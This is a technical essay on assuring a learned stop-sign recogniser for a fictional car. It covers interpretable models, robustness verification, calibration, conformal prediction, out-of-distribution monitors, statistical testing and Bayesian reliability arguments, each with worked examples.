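In Rudin's example, a network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training set. For the fictional car, one prototype might be a corner of the octagon, with a weight of 2, and another the lettering, with a weight of 3. If a muddy sign's similarities to them are 0.9 and 0.1, its score is (2 × 0.9) + (3 × 0.1) = 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1. An investigator could see that the lettering contributed only 0.3. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from.

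The similarities, however, still come from convolutional layers that people can't interpret. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that carefully chosen noise or JPEG compression could make a prototype network's similarities stop matching what people see. Reviewers may also trust the explanations too much. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of visual explanation, including saliency maps and prototypes, on people. The explanations made people trust even incorrect predictions, and didn't help them enough to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

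Concept-based classifiers make an intermediate step of the classification readable. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to predict concepts that people had named, and then to compute the class from those concepts alone. On bird photographs and knee X-rays, the accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks. People have to label the concepts in the training images, which takes more work than labelling only the class.

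A stop-sign recogniser could use four concepts: red, octagonal, white border and the word "STOP". Suppose it misses each concept in 1 of 1,000 encounters, independently. A rule that requires all four would then miss about 4 signs in 1,000. A rule that requires any three would miss only about 6 in a million, but would also report more things that aren't stop signs. The team can read this rule, change it and work out the effect without retraining. In practice, the misses wouldn't be independent, because fog hides all four concepts at once. The network may also measure something other than what a concept's name suggests. For example, its "red" output might partly depend on the white line at the junction.

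Rudin's case therefore holds better for the final step of an image model than for the whole model. One of her policy proposals would still suit a development log. She suggests that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A team that trains a prototype or concept-based network alongside its preferred model can then report how much accuracy, if any, it would have lost by choosing the interpretable one, instead of assuming that the loss would have been too large.

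### Proving that small changes don't matter

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model has some property for every input in a given region. The usual property for image classifiers is local robustness. A model is locally robust at an image x, for a distance ε, if

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i

A proof of local robustness is stronger evidence than an unsuccessful attack, because it rules out every harmful change within a given distance of the input, including any the attacker missed.

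No computer can try every x′, so verifiers calculate ranges instead, a method called bound propagation. Consider a toy recogniser with two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

score = a − b + 0.3

It reports a sign if the score is above 0. For the image (0.6, 0.4), both neurons output 0.2 and the score is 0.3. To check ε = 0.1, the verifier works forward through the network:

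1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a lies between 0 and 0.4. The same calculation gives the same range for b.
3. The score is therefore at least 0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1.

This bound is too pessimistic to prove that the recogniser always reports the sign. It combines a = 0 with b = 0.4, but no image can produce both, because the first requires x₁ = 0.5 and the second requires x₁ = 0.7. A better verifier tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. Neither neuron's input falls below 0 here, so the score equals (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) + 0.3 = 1.1 − 2x₂. Since x₂ is at most 0.5, the score is at least 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

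| ε | Lower bound from separate ranges | Smallest score possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Robust, and the simple method proves it |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Robust, but the proof needs the dependence on x₁ and x₂ |
| 0.14 | −0.18 | 0.02 | Robust, but the proof also needs separate cases |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 | Not robust: the image (0.6, 0.6) scores −0.10 |

At ε = 0.14, each neuron may output 0 or a positive number, depending on the image. The verifier can split the problem into four cases and find a bound for each. With n undecided neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Good verifiers avoid most of these splits, but this growth is the main reason large networks are hard to verify.

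Decision trees are much easier to verify. If a tree tests whether more than 30% of a region is red, and a disturbance to the image can lower that share only from 34% to 31%, the image stays on the same branch. A verifier can list every branch that an image could reach, but it still has to calculate how much the disturbance can change each feature.

### What verifiers attempt in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 30 benchmarks with 3,618 tasks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds that track the inputs with splitting into cases. These are some of the networks and properties:

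| Network | Size | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | The advice obeys a rule over whole ranges of aircraft states |
| Reduced vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | Same class for ε = 1/255 |
| Handwritten-digit classifier | 342,000–855,000 parameters | Same class when the digit is slanted |
| German traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters, nearly all +1 or −1 | Same class for five values of ε |
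| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | Input of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still reports the same object |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same class when between one pixel and all of them change |

Tools could attempt to verify each network on this list, but may not have proved the property. The tasks also don't represent ordinary images. For the transformers, the proposers removed images that an attack could break and images that a simple method could already verify, leaving only the difficult cases in between.

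Some of these models could be verified only because their designers simplified the algorithm. The transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, and use a type of normalisation that is easier to analyse. Their accuracy on undamaged images is 59.78% and 62.21%, on a ten-class data set where ordinary networks exceed 90%. The YOLO model has a much smaller backbone than the original. One of the three traffic-sign models, whose parameters are all +1 or −1, classifies 81.54% of German signs correctly. The best of the three classifies 96.45% correctly, although it receives larger images. Proving that the weaker model keeps the same answer is of little use if nearly one in five of its answers is wrong.

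A team that relies on a proof must also trust the verifier. The competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and it includes benchmarks designed to expose bugs in the tools. Ladner and colleagues warn that many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. A result very close to the decision boundary can therefore change with the software that runs the network. Checking the important proofs with a second, independently written tool would reduce the risk of accepting a wrong one.

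### Why ε is a poor measure of bad weather

The standard objection to local robustness is that ε doesn't correspond to the ways images change on a road. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the images within ε = 0.5 of any photograph include a plain mid-grey rectangle. If a classifier were robust at 0.5 for both a stop sign and a "give way" sign, it would have to give the grey rectangle both classes. So ε must stay below 0.5 for at least one of them. Yet moving the camera by one pixel can turn a red pixel at the edge of a letter white, which may change its green value by 0.75. A harmless shift can therefore change an image by more than any ε at which a useful classifier could be robust.

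Fog creates a similar mismatch. If fog with a brightness of 0.9 replaces a third of the light from a sign 20 metres away, a pixel value of 0.1 becomes about 0.36. That change is about 67 times the 1/255 in the transformer benchmark.

Proving that a model is robust around known images also doesn't show how well it will perform on different ones. The most accurate traffic-sign model in the competition scored 96.45% on German signs but 88.17% on Belgian ones, a drop that local robustness around the German test images wouldn't have predicted.

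Developers can answer part of the objection by choosing a better region. They can put a formula for the disturbance in front of the network and let the verifier vary only the formula's inputs, much as DeepCert varies a single haze level, rather than every pixel separately. The digit benchmark does this with a generative model that slants the digits. Ladner and colleagues describe robustness to such real-world shifts as less studied than robustness to changes of bounded size. A proof of this kind covers only the images the generator can produce, so if the generated fog is smoother than real fog, the proof does not cover real fog.

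Local robustness is still useful evidence that a model can withstand slight sensor noise and the crafted changes that ordinary tests miss. If a verifier proves robustness for 950 of 1,000 correctly classified test images, no attack within ε can reduce the number of correct answers on those 1,000 images below 950. This may justify preferring an algorithm where someone could tamper with the input. A proof at ε = 1/255 adds little evidence that the car will stay within its limit on missed signs in ordinary weather.

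### Calibration

A monitor that runs in the car needs some measure of how far to trust each answer. The model's confidence is the obvious candidate if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual chance of being right. To check this, testers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error combines the differences:

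ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − average confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and n the total.

A model with an ECE of zero can still be overconfident in some conditions. Suppose that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 come from daytime and 20% from night-time. If 95% of the daytime answers and 70% of the night-time answers are right, the overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which matches the confidence. But 30% of the night-time answers are wrong, three times the 10% that their confidence implies. A team therefore has to check calibration separately in each condition.

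Calibration also doesn't measure skill. A model that gave every image a 30% chance of showing a stop sign would be perfectly calibrated on a data set where 30% of images showed one, but useless. If a detector returns no box for a sign, there is usually no confidence score to check.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes instead of a single answer, works with any classifier. It needs n labelled examples that played no part in training:

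1. For each example, calculate sᵢ = 1 − (the model's confidence in the true class). A high value means that the model did badly.
2. Choose the tolerated error rate α, and let q be the k-th smallest of these values, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new image x, return every class whose confidence is high enough:

C(x) = {y : 1 − p_y(x) ≤ q}

The guarantee is P(true class is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

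With nine examples and α = 0.2, k is 8. If the nine values are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.65 and 0.80, then q is 0.65, and the set contains every class with a confidence of at least 0.35. An image with confidences of 0.48 for "stop", 0.40 for "no entry" and 0.12 for "give way" gets the set {stop, no entry}.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the nine examples and the new image is equally likely. So the new image's value is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It is among the eight smallest with probability 8/10, in which case the set contains the true class.

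The fictional car could use this by stopping whenever "stop" is in the set. To control misses, the team would calibrate on stop signs only, with one value per encounter. For α = 0.001, the team would need at least 999 encounters. With exactly 999, q is the largest value, so one strange encounter could make the car stop for almost anything.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 999 encounters, there is about a 37% chance that the team's set gives a miss rate above 1 in 1,000. Patel and Jung instead use Learn then Test, which keeps the error rate below the limit with a stated probability.

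Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for bad classifiers as well as good ones, because a bad classifier gets larger prediction sets. The guarantee therefore can't show that an algorithm is suitable, but the size of the sets can help to compare algorithms. If one network needs an average of 1.1 classes per set to reach the required rate and another needs 2.5, the first will cause fewer unnecessary stops. Patel and Jung point out a similar weakness in their own limit on wrong detections, which is an average over frames. A detector that accepts detections in fewer than 1% of frames meets a 1% limit even if every accepted detection is wrong.

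Exchangeability is the method's weakest assumption. Frames from the same approach don't satisfy it, and neither do summer calibration images combined with winter driving. Patel and Jung describe two partial remedies. If only the mix of inputs changes, a team can restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration example by how often its kind occurs in use relative to the calibration set. A team can also calibrate separately for each condition, but the result becomes uninformative where a condition has few examples. Neither remedy helps with a kind of sign that nobody has recorded.

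### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For those signs, the car needs out-of-distribution detection, which flags unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews its use in safety-critical systems and distinguishes three situations for a traffic-sign recogniser. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the training set has too few images of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that is in the training data. More data would probably help with the rare sign, while the unlearned sign may be a reason to change the algorithm or its settings.

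Some detection methods use the recogniser's own outputs. The red advertisement with raw scores of 6, 1 and 1 had a softmax confidence of 98.7% in "stop". A genuine stop sign with raw scores of 12, 7 and 7 gets exactly the same confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An energy-based method uses the sum in the softmax formula, which keeps the difference:

ln Σ e^(zⱼ) ≈ 6.0 for the advertisement and 12.0 for the sign

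A threshold of 9 would separate the two. But this works only if the network gives lower raw scores to unfamiliar objects, and another network with the same miss rate might not do so.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are part of the model, from wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. They note that a filter's performance is closely tied to the model's. A wrapper can give an independent prediction, but they find that wrappers are often model-specific too. In a comparison they cite of five methods for scoring unfamiliarity, none was best across all data sets and models, although the plain softmax confidence did best overall. In another study, 20 detection methods performed worse when the training labels contained errors, and many couldn't distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one that the model had misclassified.

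A team therefore has to test the monitor together with each candidate model. If the team replaces a convolutional network with a transformer, its evidence about the old model and its monitor no longer applies. If two algorithms have similar miss rates, the team could even choose the one with the better monitor.

The unfamiliar inputs that are hardest to detect are those that closely resemble familiar ones, such as a new version of the stop sign with the same shape and colours. Large pretrained models may help. Hodge and colleagues cite one that detected such inputs with over 90% accuracy, but only after researchers gave it the names of the unfamiliar classes. Hodge and colleagues also say that ensembles of networks, a common way to estimate uncertainty, aren't sufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time.

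Even a good monitor raises many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 in 500 signs the car encounters is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90% of unfamiliar signs and 5% of familiar ones. In 10,000 encounters, it flags 18 of the 20 unfamiliar signs and 499 familiar ones. The car would slow down about once every 190 kilometres, and more than 96% of those slowdowns would be unnecessary. But the rate of unflagged unfamiliar signs would fall from 2 per 1,000 encounters to 0.2. That reduction may justify the extra slowdowns on an empty country road but not in heavy traffic.

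Hodge and colleagues object to equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe", because a system can handle many unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. They want developers to set numerical requirements for the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates and to analyse how each error affects the whole system. In the car, the monitor must also examine the whole image, not just the detector's boxes, but a sign 16 pixels wide may barely affect a measurement over the whole frame.

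A monitor can also measure the operating conditions directly. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes such a monitor for a self-parking car that must detect pedestrians. It combines uncertainty from the data and the model with current measurements of light, rain, fog and speed in a Bayesian network, a graph of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The network estimates how likely the detector is to behave correctly at that moment, and how uncertain that estimate is.

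This monitor also shows why readable parts are useful. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees to refine the limits of safe operation from simulated drives, and they print the resulting rules. For a low sun, one pair of rules places the car inside its limits when the vehicle lighting is at most 60.48 lux and outside them when it is brighter. It seems odd that more light would make pedestrian detection less safe. The rule could reflect glare or a quirk of the simulated drives. A reviewer can quickly notice the oddity and ask about it, which would be almost impossible if the same limit were encoded in a network's weights.

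### When a less accurate algorithm is the better choice

A readable model is unsuitable if it exceeds the limit on misses. Choosing between a readable model and an opaque one therefore involves a trade-off only when both meet the limit and the opaque one does so by a wider margin. The readable model can then be safer, despite being less accurate, if inspection is likely to find faults that the tests would not reveal.

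Suppose an opaque network misses 0.5 signs per 1,000 in testing and a concept-based one misses 0.8. Either could have a hidden fault, such as reliance on the white line, that raises its miss rate on the road to 10 per 1,000. If the chance of an undiscovered fault is 10% for the opaque network and inspection reduces it to 2% for the other, the expected miss rates are:

- Opaque network: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 per 1,000
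- Concept-based network: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 0.98 per 1,000

If the opaque network has only a 3% chance of a hidden fault, its expected rate falls to about 0.79 and it becomes the better choice. The decision depends on how many faults inspection finds, and the results of Kim and colleagues are a reason not to assume that it finds most of them.

To test whether concept-based networks make faults easier to find, a team can deliberately train some models to rely on the white line, mix them with sound ones, and ask reviewers who don't know which is which to identify the faulty ones. If reviewers do no better with the concept-based networks than with saliency maps of the opaque ones, the readable model loses its main advantage and the team should choose the more accurate network. If they do much better, the case for giving up some accuracy is strong, especially if the team expects to retrain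 often, since each new model could have a new hidden fault.

SCSC suggests combining several algorithms, in series or in parallel, where a simple one can't perform well enough alone. For example, a neural network that detects stop signs could be combined with a readable check for red octagons. If the check can only reject the network's detections, it reduces false positives but increases missed signs. If it can also report signs itself, it can be worth including even if it is much less accurate than the network.

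## Choosing one model and testing it

Suppose the fictional car's team trains a network, freezes it, drives the car past thousands of stop signs and records no misses. Arguing that the learning algorithm was suitable may then seem unnecessary, because the car will run only this network and the team has tested it. The FAA's view that evaluation should focus on the deployed product also suggests this.

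The objection is mostly right if the model is fixed and won't be retrained, the limit is no stricter than 1 in 1,000, and the test encounters are a random sample of those the car will have. The claim about the algorithm matters if any of these conditions fails, or if the team picked the model from many candidates.

### How many encounters a test needs

If a model misses a fraction p of signs and the misses are independent, the probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.001, this falls below 5% once n reaches 2,995. A team that records no misses in 2,995 encounters can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the model misses at most 1 sign in 1,000. With a stop sign every 10 kilometres, this test requires about 30,000 kilometres of driving.

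A test that tolerates some misses has to be longer:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a model at the limit passes | Chance that a model with half the allowed miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 5% | 31% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 5% | 77% |

The shortest test rejects most models that are only twice as good as required, but a model that misses 1 sign in 10,000 passes it 74% of the time. An algorithm that reliably produces models far better than the limit therefore saves the team a lot of driving.

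The team has to fix the number of encounters in advance. If it plans for 2,995, sees one miss and then extends the test to 4,740, a model whose miss rate is exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The encounters have to be independent, so driving past the same junction 100 times adds little evidence. They also have to be a random sample, so deliberately difficult verification data would need reweighting first.

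"95% confidence" means that a model exactly at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time. The probability that a passing model meets the limit is different, because it depends on how often the algorithm produces good models.

### Limits too strict to test

The number of encounters grows in proportion to the strictness of the limit:

| Limit | Encounters without a miss | Driving |
|---|---|---|
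| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30,000 km |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300,000 km |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 30 million km |

The second row applies to a city where 1 missed sign in 100 leads to a crash. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, would take six years to complete the testing in the third row, and any change to the model would mean starting again.

Safety engineers faced this problem long before they used neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure in a 10-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

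They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that engineers have found and fixed. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The method suits a learned recogniser even less, because retraining can change every weight and introduce new misses, whereas fixing a bug leaves most of a program unchanged.

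Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing could reach the same target in 1.32 years. Stop signs are fairly rare, and a computer replaying one recorded encounter a second could process 3 million in 35 days, but someone first has to drive the 30 million kilometres to record them.

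Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most demanding requirements are often at or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often showing that a system meets them than building one that does. They also showed that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some period without failure has only about an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the levels of reliability assessors can scientifically justify claiming are relatively modest.

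The car's limit of 1 in 1,000 is modest enough that its team can check by testing that the recogniser meets it. A team with a limit of 1 in a million can't rely on testing alone. It has to lower the demand on the recogniser, for example with a map or a second sensor, or bring in other evidence, possibly about the learning algorithm.

### Picking one model from twenty

Teams rarely train only one model. Suppose a team trains 20, all of them exactly at the limit, and tests each on 2,995 encounters. Each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

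1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The team would then report a model that passed at 95% confidence, although this outcome was more likely than not even with 20 borderline models.

The simplest correction is to divide the accepted 5% risk by the number of candidates, which leaves 0.25% for each. The overall risk then stays at or below 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. At 0.25%, a zero-miss test needs 5,989 encounters.

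In practice the team would test all 20 candidates on the same encounters. If they tend to miss the same signs, they tend to pass or fail together, and the chance of at least one pass falls from 64% towards 5%. The corrected test may then be longer than necessary, but it is still valid because the sum doesn't require independence.

The team can avoid the correction by choosing the winner with the internal test data and testing only that model on 2,995 fresh encounters. If the winner fails, the team will want to try the runner-up, and a second attempt raises the risk to nearly 10%. A team that wants two attempts can plan for them by using 3,688 fresh encounters in each.

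### Reusing the test data

Verification data are expensive, so a team may want to use the same 5,989 encounters again after each failure. Whether it can depends on what the developers learn from the test. Suppose the verifiers report only "pass" or "fail", and the team stops at the first pass. When the developers build each new model, they know only that all earlier ones failed. They would have built the same models whichever signs caused the failures, so the correction for 20 candidates still holds.

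It no longer holds if the verifiers also show the developers which signs the model missed. No correction based on the number 20 accounts for this, because the developers could have built a different model for every possible list of misses.

Evidence from research benchmarks suggests that reusing a test set does less damage than one might fear. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. But models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones, and the team attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues,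 2019) compared public and final scores in more than a hundred machine-learning competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These results are reassuring about rankings but less so about whether a model meets a strict limit. An optimistic bias of 0.1 percentage points would hardly show in a benchmark where models are wrong 20% of the time, but it equals the entire limit in the car's test. The drop on the new ImageNet images is also a warning, because careful researchers tried to repeat a data collection and ended up with a noticeably harder test.

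### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a fair test can't distinguish between models that differ only in situations the test doesn't cover. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave very differently on data from outside that distribution.

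Their simplest example is an epidemic. In its early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious, so the early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs of values fit the data equally well, but in the standard model the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% with the first pair and below 5% with the second. The forecast can therefore depend on the initial guess used in fitting.

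D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They also took one larger pretrained network, BiT, and trained 30 copies of it further from different random starts. They then tested all of them on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on severely damaged copies, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. These are the average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

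| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On pixelated images, two standard deviations either side of the average spanned about 15% to 25%. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. Pairs of copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images, even though their accuracies were almost identical.

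D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten versions, again varying only the random start of the last training stage, and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Performance varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. The new camera supplied only 287 test images, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't easily explain the larger variation.

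*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image models and found that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on several kinds of unfamiliar data, although the relationship was weaker for some kinds of artificial image damage. This limits the earlier result without contradicting it. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data will usually also beat one with 70% on unfamiliar images, but these scores are little help in choosing between two models that both reach 90%. A team choosing a final model is usually comparing models with similar scores, so the warning from D'Amour and colleagues still applies.

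### What several training runs show

Developers can't tell from a single trained model whether its weakness in fog comes from the algorithm or from an unlucky random seed. If ten runs of the same algorithm all miss too many signs in fog, the cause is probably something they share, such as the data or the model family. If only three do, the training data don't determine how a model should handle fog, so its performance there depends on chance.

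This makes repeated training one of the few direct tests of a learning algorithm. The calculation is the same as for encounters, but counts training runs instead. If ten runs all produce a model that passes, the team can be 95% confident that at least 74% of future runs would pass the same test. To claim at least 95% of future runs with the same confidence, it would need 59 runs without a failure. Training 59 large networks may be too expensive, but ten is realistic for many recognisers. The claim holds only for that data and that test, so if the test contains no fog, the claim doesn't cover performance in fog, even after 59 passes.

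The spread between runs can also change which algorithm a team prefers. Suppose the team sets a separate limit of 6 misses per 1,000 encounters in fog. One algorithm's ten models miss between 1 and 9, with an average of 4. Another's miss between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. The first algorithm has the better average and the best single model, and a team that will never retrain could choose that model and confirm it on new foggy encounters. A team that retrains every time the road authority introduces a sign would probably do better with the second algorithm, whose ten models all meet the limit.

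The team can also try to reduce the spread. D'Amour and colleagues recommend constraining training to favour the behaviour the application needs, and their results suggest this need not reduce ordinary accuracy. For the car, the team could add foggy copies of the training images and repeat the ten runs. If the new models miss fewer signs in fog and agree more closely, the team has evidence that it improved the algorithm, whereas a single better model could have been luck.

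### Choosing among models that all pass

In the worked example of Paterson and colleagues, the developers train many candidates and find several that meet the limits on both misses and false positives. They suggest choosing a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose the car's team has four candidates that meet both limits:

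| Model | Misses per 1,000 encounters | False stops per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The team can drop C, because B is better on both measures. A, B and D are all Pareto-optimal, so choosing among them requires a judgement about how much harm each error does. The car's limit assumed that 1 missed sign in 1,000 leads to a crash. The answer then depends on how often a false stop does:

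| Model | Crashes per 10 million km if 1 false stop in 100,000 causes one | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.84 | 1.2 |

The team should choose A for quiet roads and D for dense traffic. For values in between, such as 1 false stop in 30,000, B is best. The development log should therefore record both the choice and the assumed harm of a false stop, so that someone can revisit the decision if the car moves to busier roads.

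Measured differences between good candidates may be too small to trust. In 3,000 encounters, A would miss about one sign on average and B one or two, so chance could easily reverse their ranking. The team should also compare the candidates over a range of score thresholds, because A with a higher threshold might be as good as D.

The more measures the team adds, such as performance in fog or the spread between training runs, the fewer candidates it can eliminate, since almost every model will be best at something. It is better to turn the essential measures into limits that every model must meet and trade off only the few measures that remain.

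### Evidence about the algorithm as a prior

A model that passes a test is more likely to be acceptable if the algorithm usually produces good models. Suppose every model from an algorithm misses either 1 sign in 10,000 or slightly more than the limit of 1 in 1,000. A good model has a 74% chance of passing a test that allows no misses in 2,995 encounters, and an unacceptable one has a 5% chance. If 90% of training runs produce a good model, only 0.7% of the models that pass are unacceptable. If 10% do, 38% of the models that pass the same test are unacceptable.

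In Bayesian terms, the share of good models is a prior, a probability that someone assigns before seeing the test result. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, build a safety argument on this idea. They take the network's generalisation error, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use, and split it into three parts:

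- the error that even the best possible classifier would make, for example because annotators disagree about a label
- the extra error of the best model in the chosen family
- the further extra error of the particular model that training found.

The choice of model family determines the second part, and training aims to reduce the third. The suitability of a learning algorithm, which includes both, therefore has a place in the calculation. Zhao and colleagues then proceed as follows:

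1. The assessors use evidence from development to justify a limited statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000". They don't have to say how the probability spreads over all possible miss rates.
2. Among all the priors that agree with this statement, they find the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.
3. They update that prior with the test results.

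*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) first described this conservative form of Bayesian inference. An assessor could instead use a uniform prior, which treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Zhao and colleagues warn that this prior adds unjustified assumptions, though it may look neutral, and can make the conclusion dangerously optimistic.

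For the car, let θ be the prior confidence that the miss rate is at most ε = 0.0001. In the least favourable prior, the good models are only just that good, and all the others lie just above the limit p = 0.001. After n encounters without a miss, the probability that the model meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

| Prior confidence θ | Probability after 2,995 encounters without a miss | Encounters needed for 95% |
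|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 98% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 99% | 830 |

A team with good evidence for its algorithm could shorten the test by more than two-thirds, while a team with poor evidence should almost double it.

A single miss can reduce the guaranteed probability to zero. The least favourable prior is then one in which the good models never miss, so the miss would prove that the model isn't one of them. To prevent this, the assessors also have to state the lowest miss rate they consider possible. If they choose 1 in 100,000 and start with θ = 90%, one miss in 2,995 encounters still reduces the result from 99% to about 64%.

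Zhao and colleagues also suggest that assessors might have some confidence that development has reduced both avoidable parts of the error to zero, much as they might have some confidence that conventional software is free of faults. This is hard to believe of a camera recogniser, because such models fail in many ways in fog or on faded signs. Assessors could more easily defend confidence in a low but non-zero miss rate.

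Their calculation assumes independent encounters, a frozen model and an unchanging environment. They think dependence between encounters probably has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but they call for more study. For updated models, they point to an extension of the method that covers replacing a system with one its makers believe is better, as in retraining.

### Estimating reliability region by region

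Zhao and colleagues leave open where a number like 90% should come from. Three of them returned to the problem with other researchers. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate a classifier's error rate from its behaviour in many small regions of the input space:

1. They divide the inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
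2. They estimate how often an input from each cell will occur in use.
3. They sample inputs within each cell and measure the share that the model gets wrong.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results.

Their main example classifies points in a square. They divide the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, because the closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart. The average error rate over all cells is 0.30%. Most errors occur near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common, so weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it raises the estimate to 0.49%.

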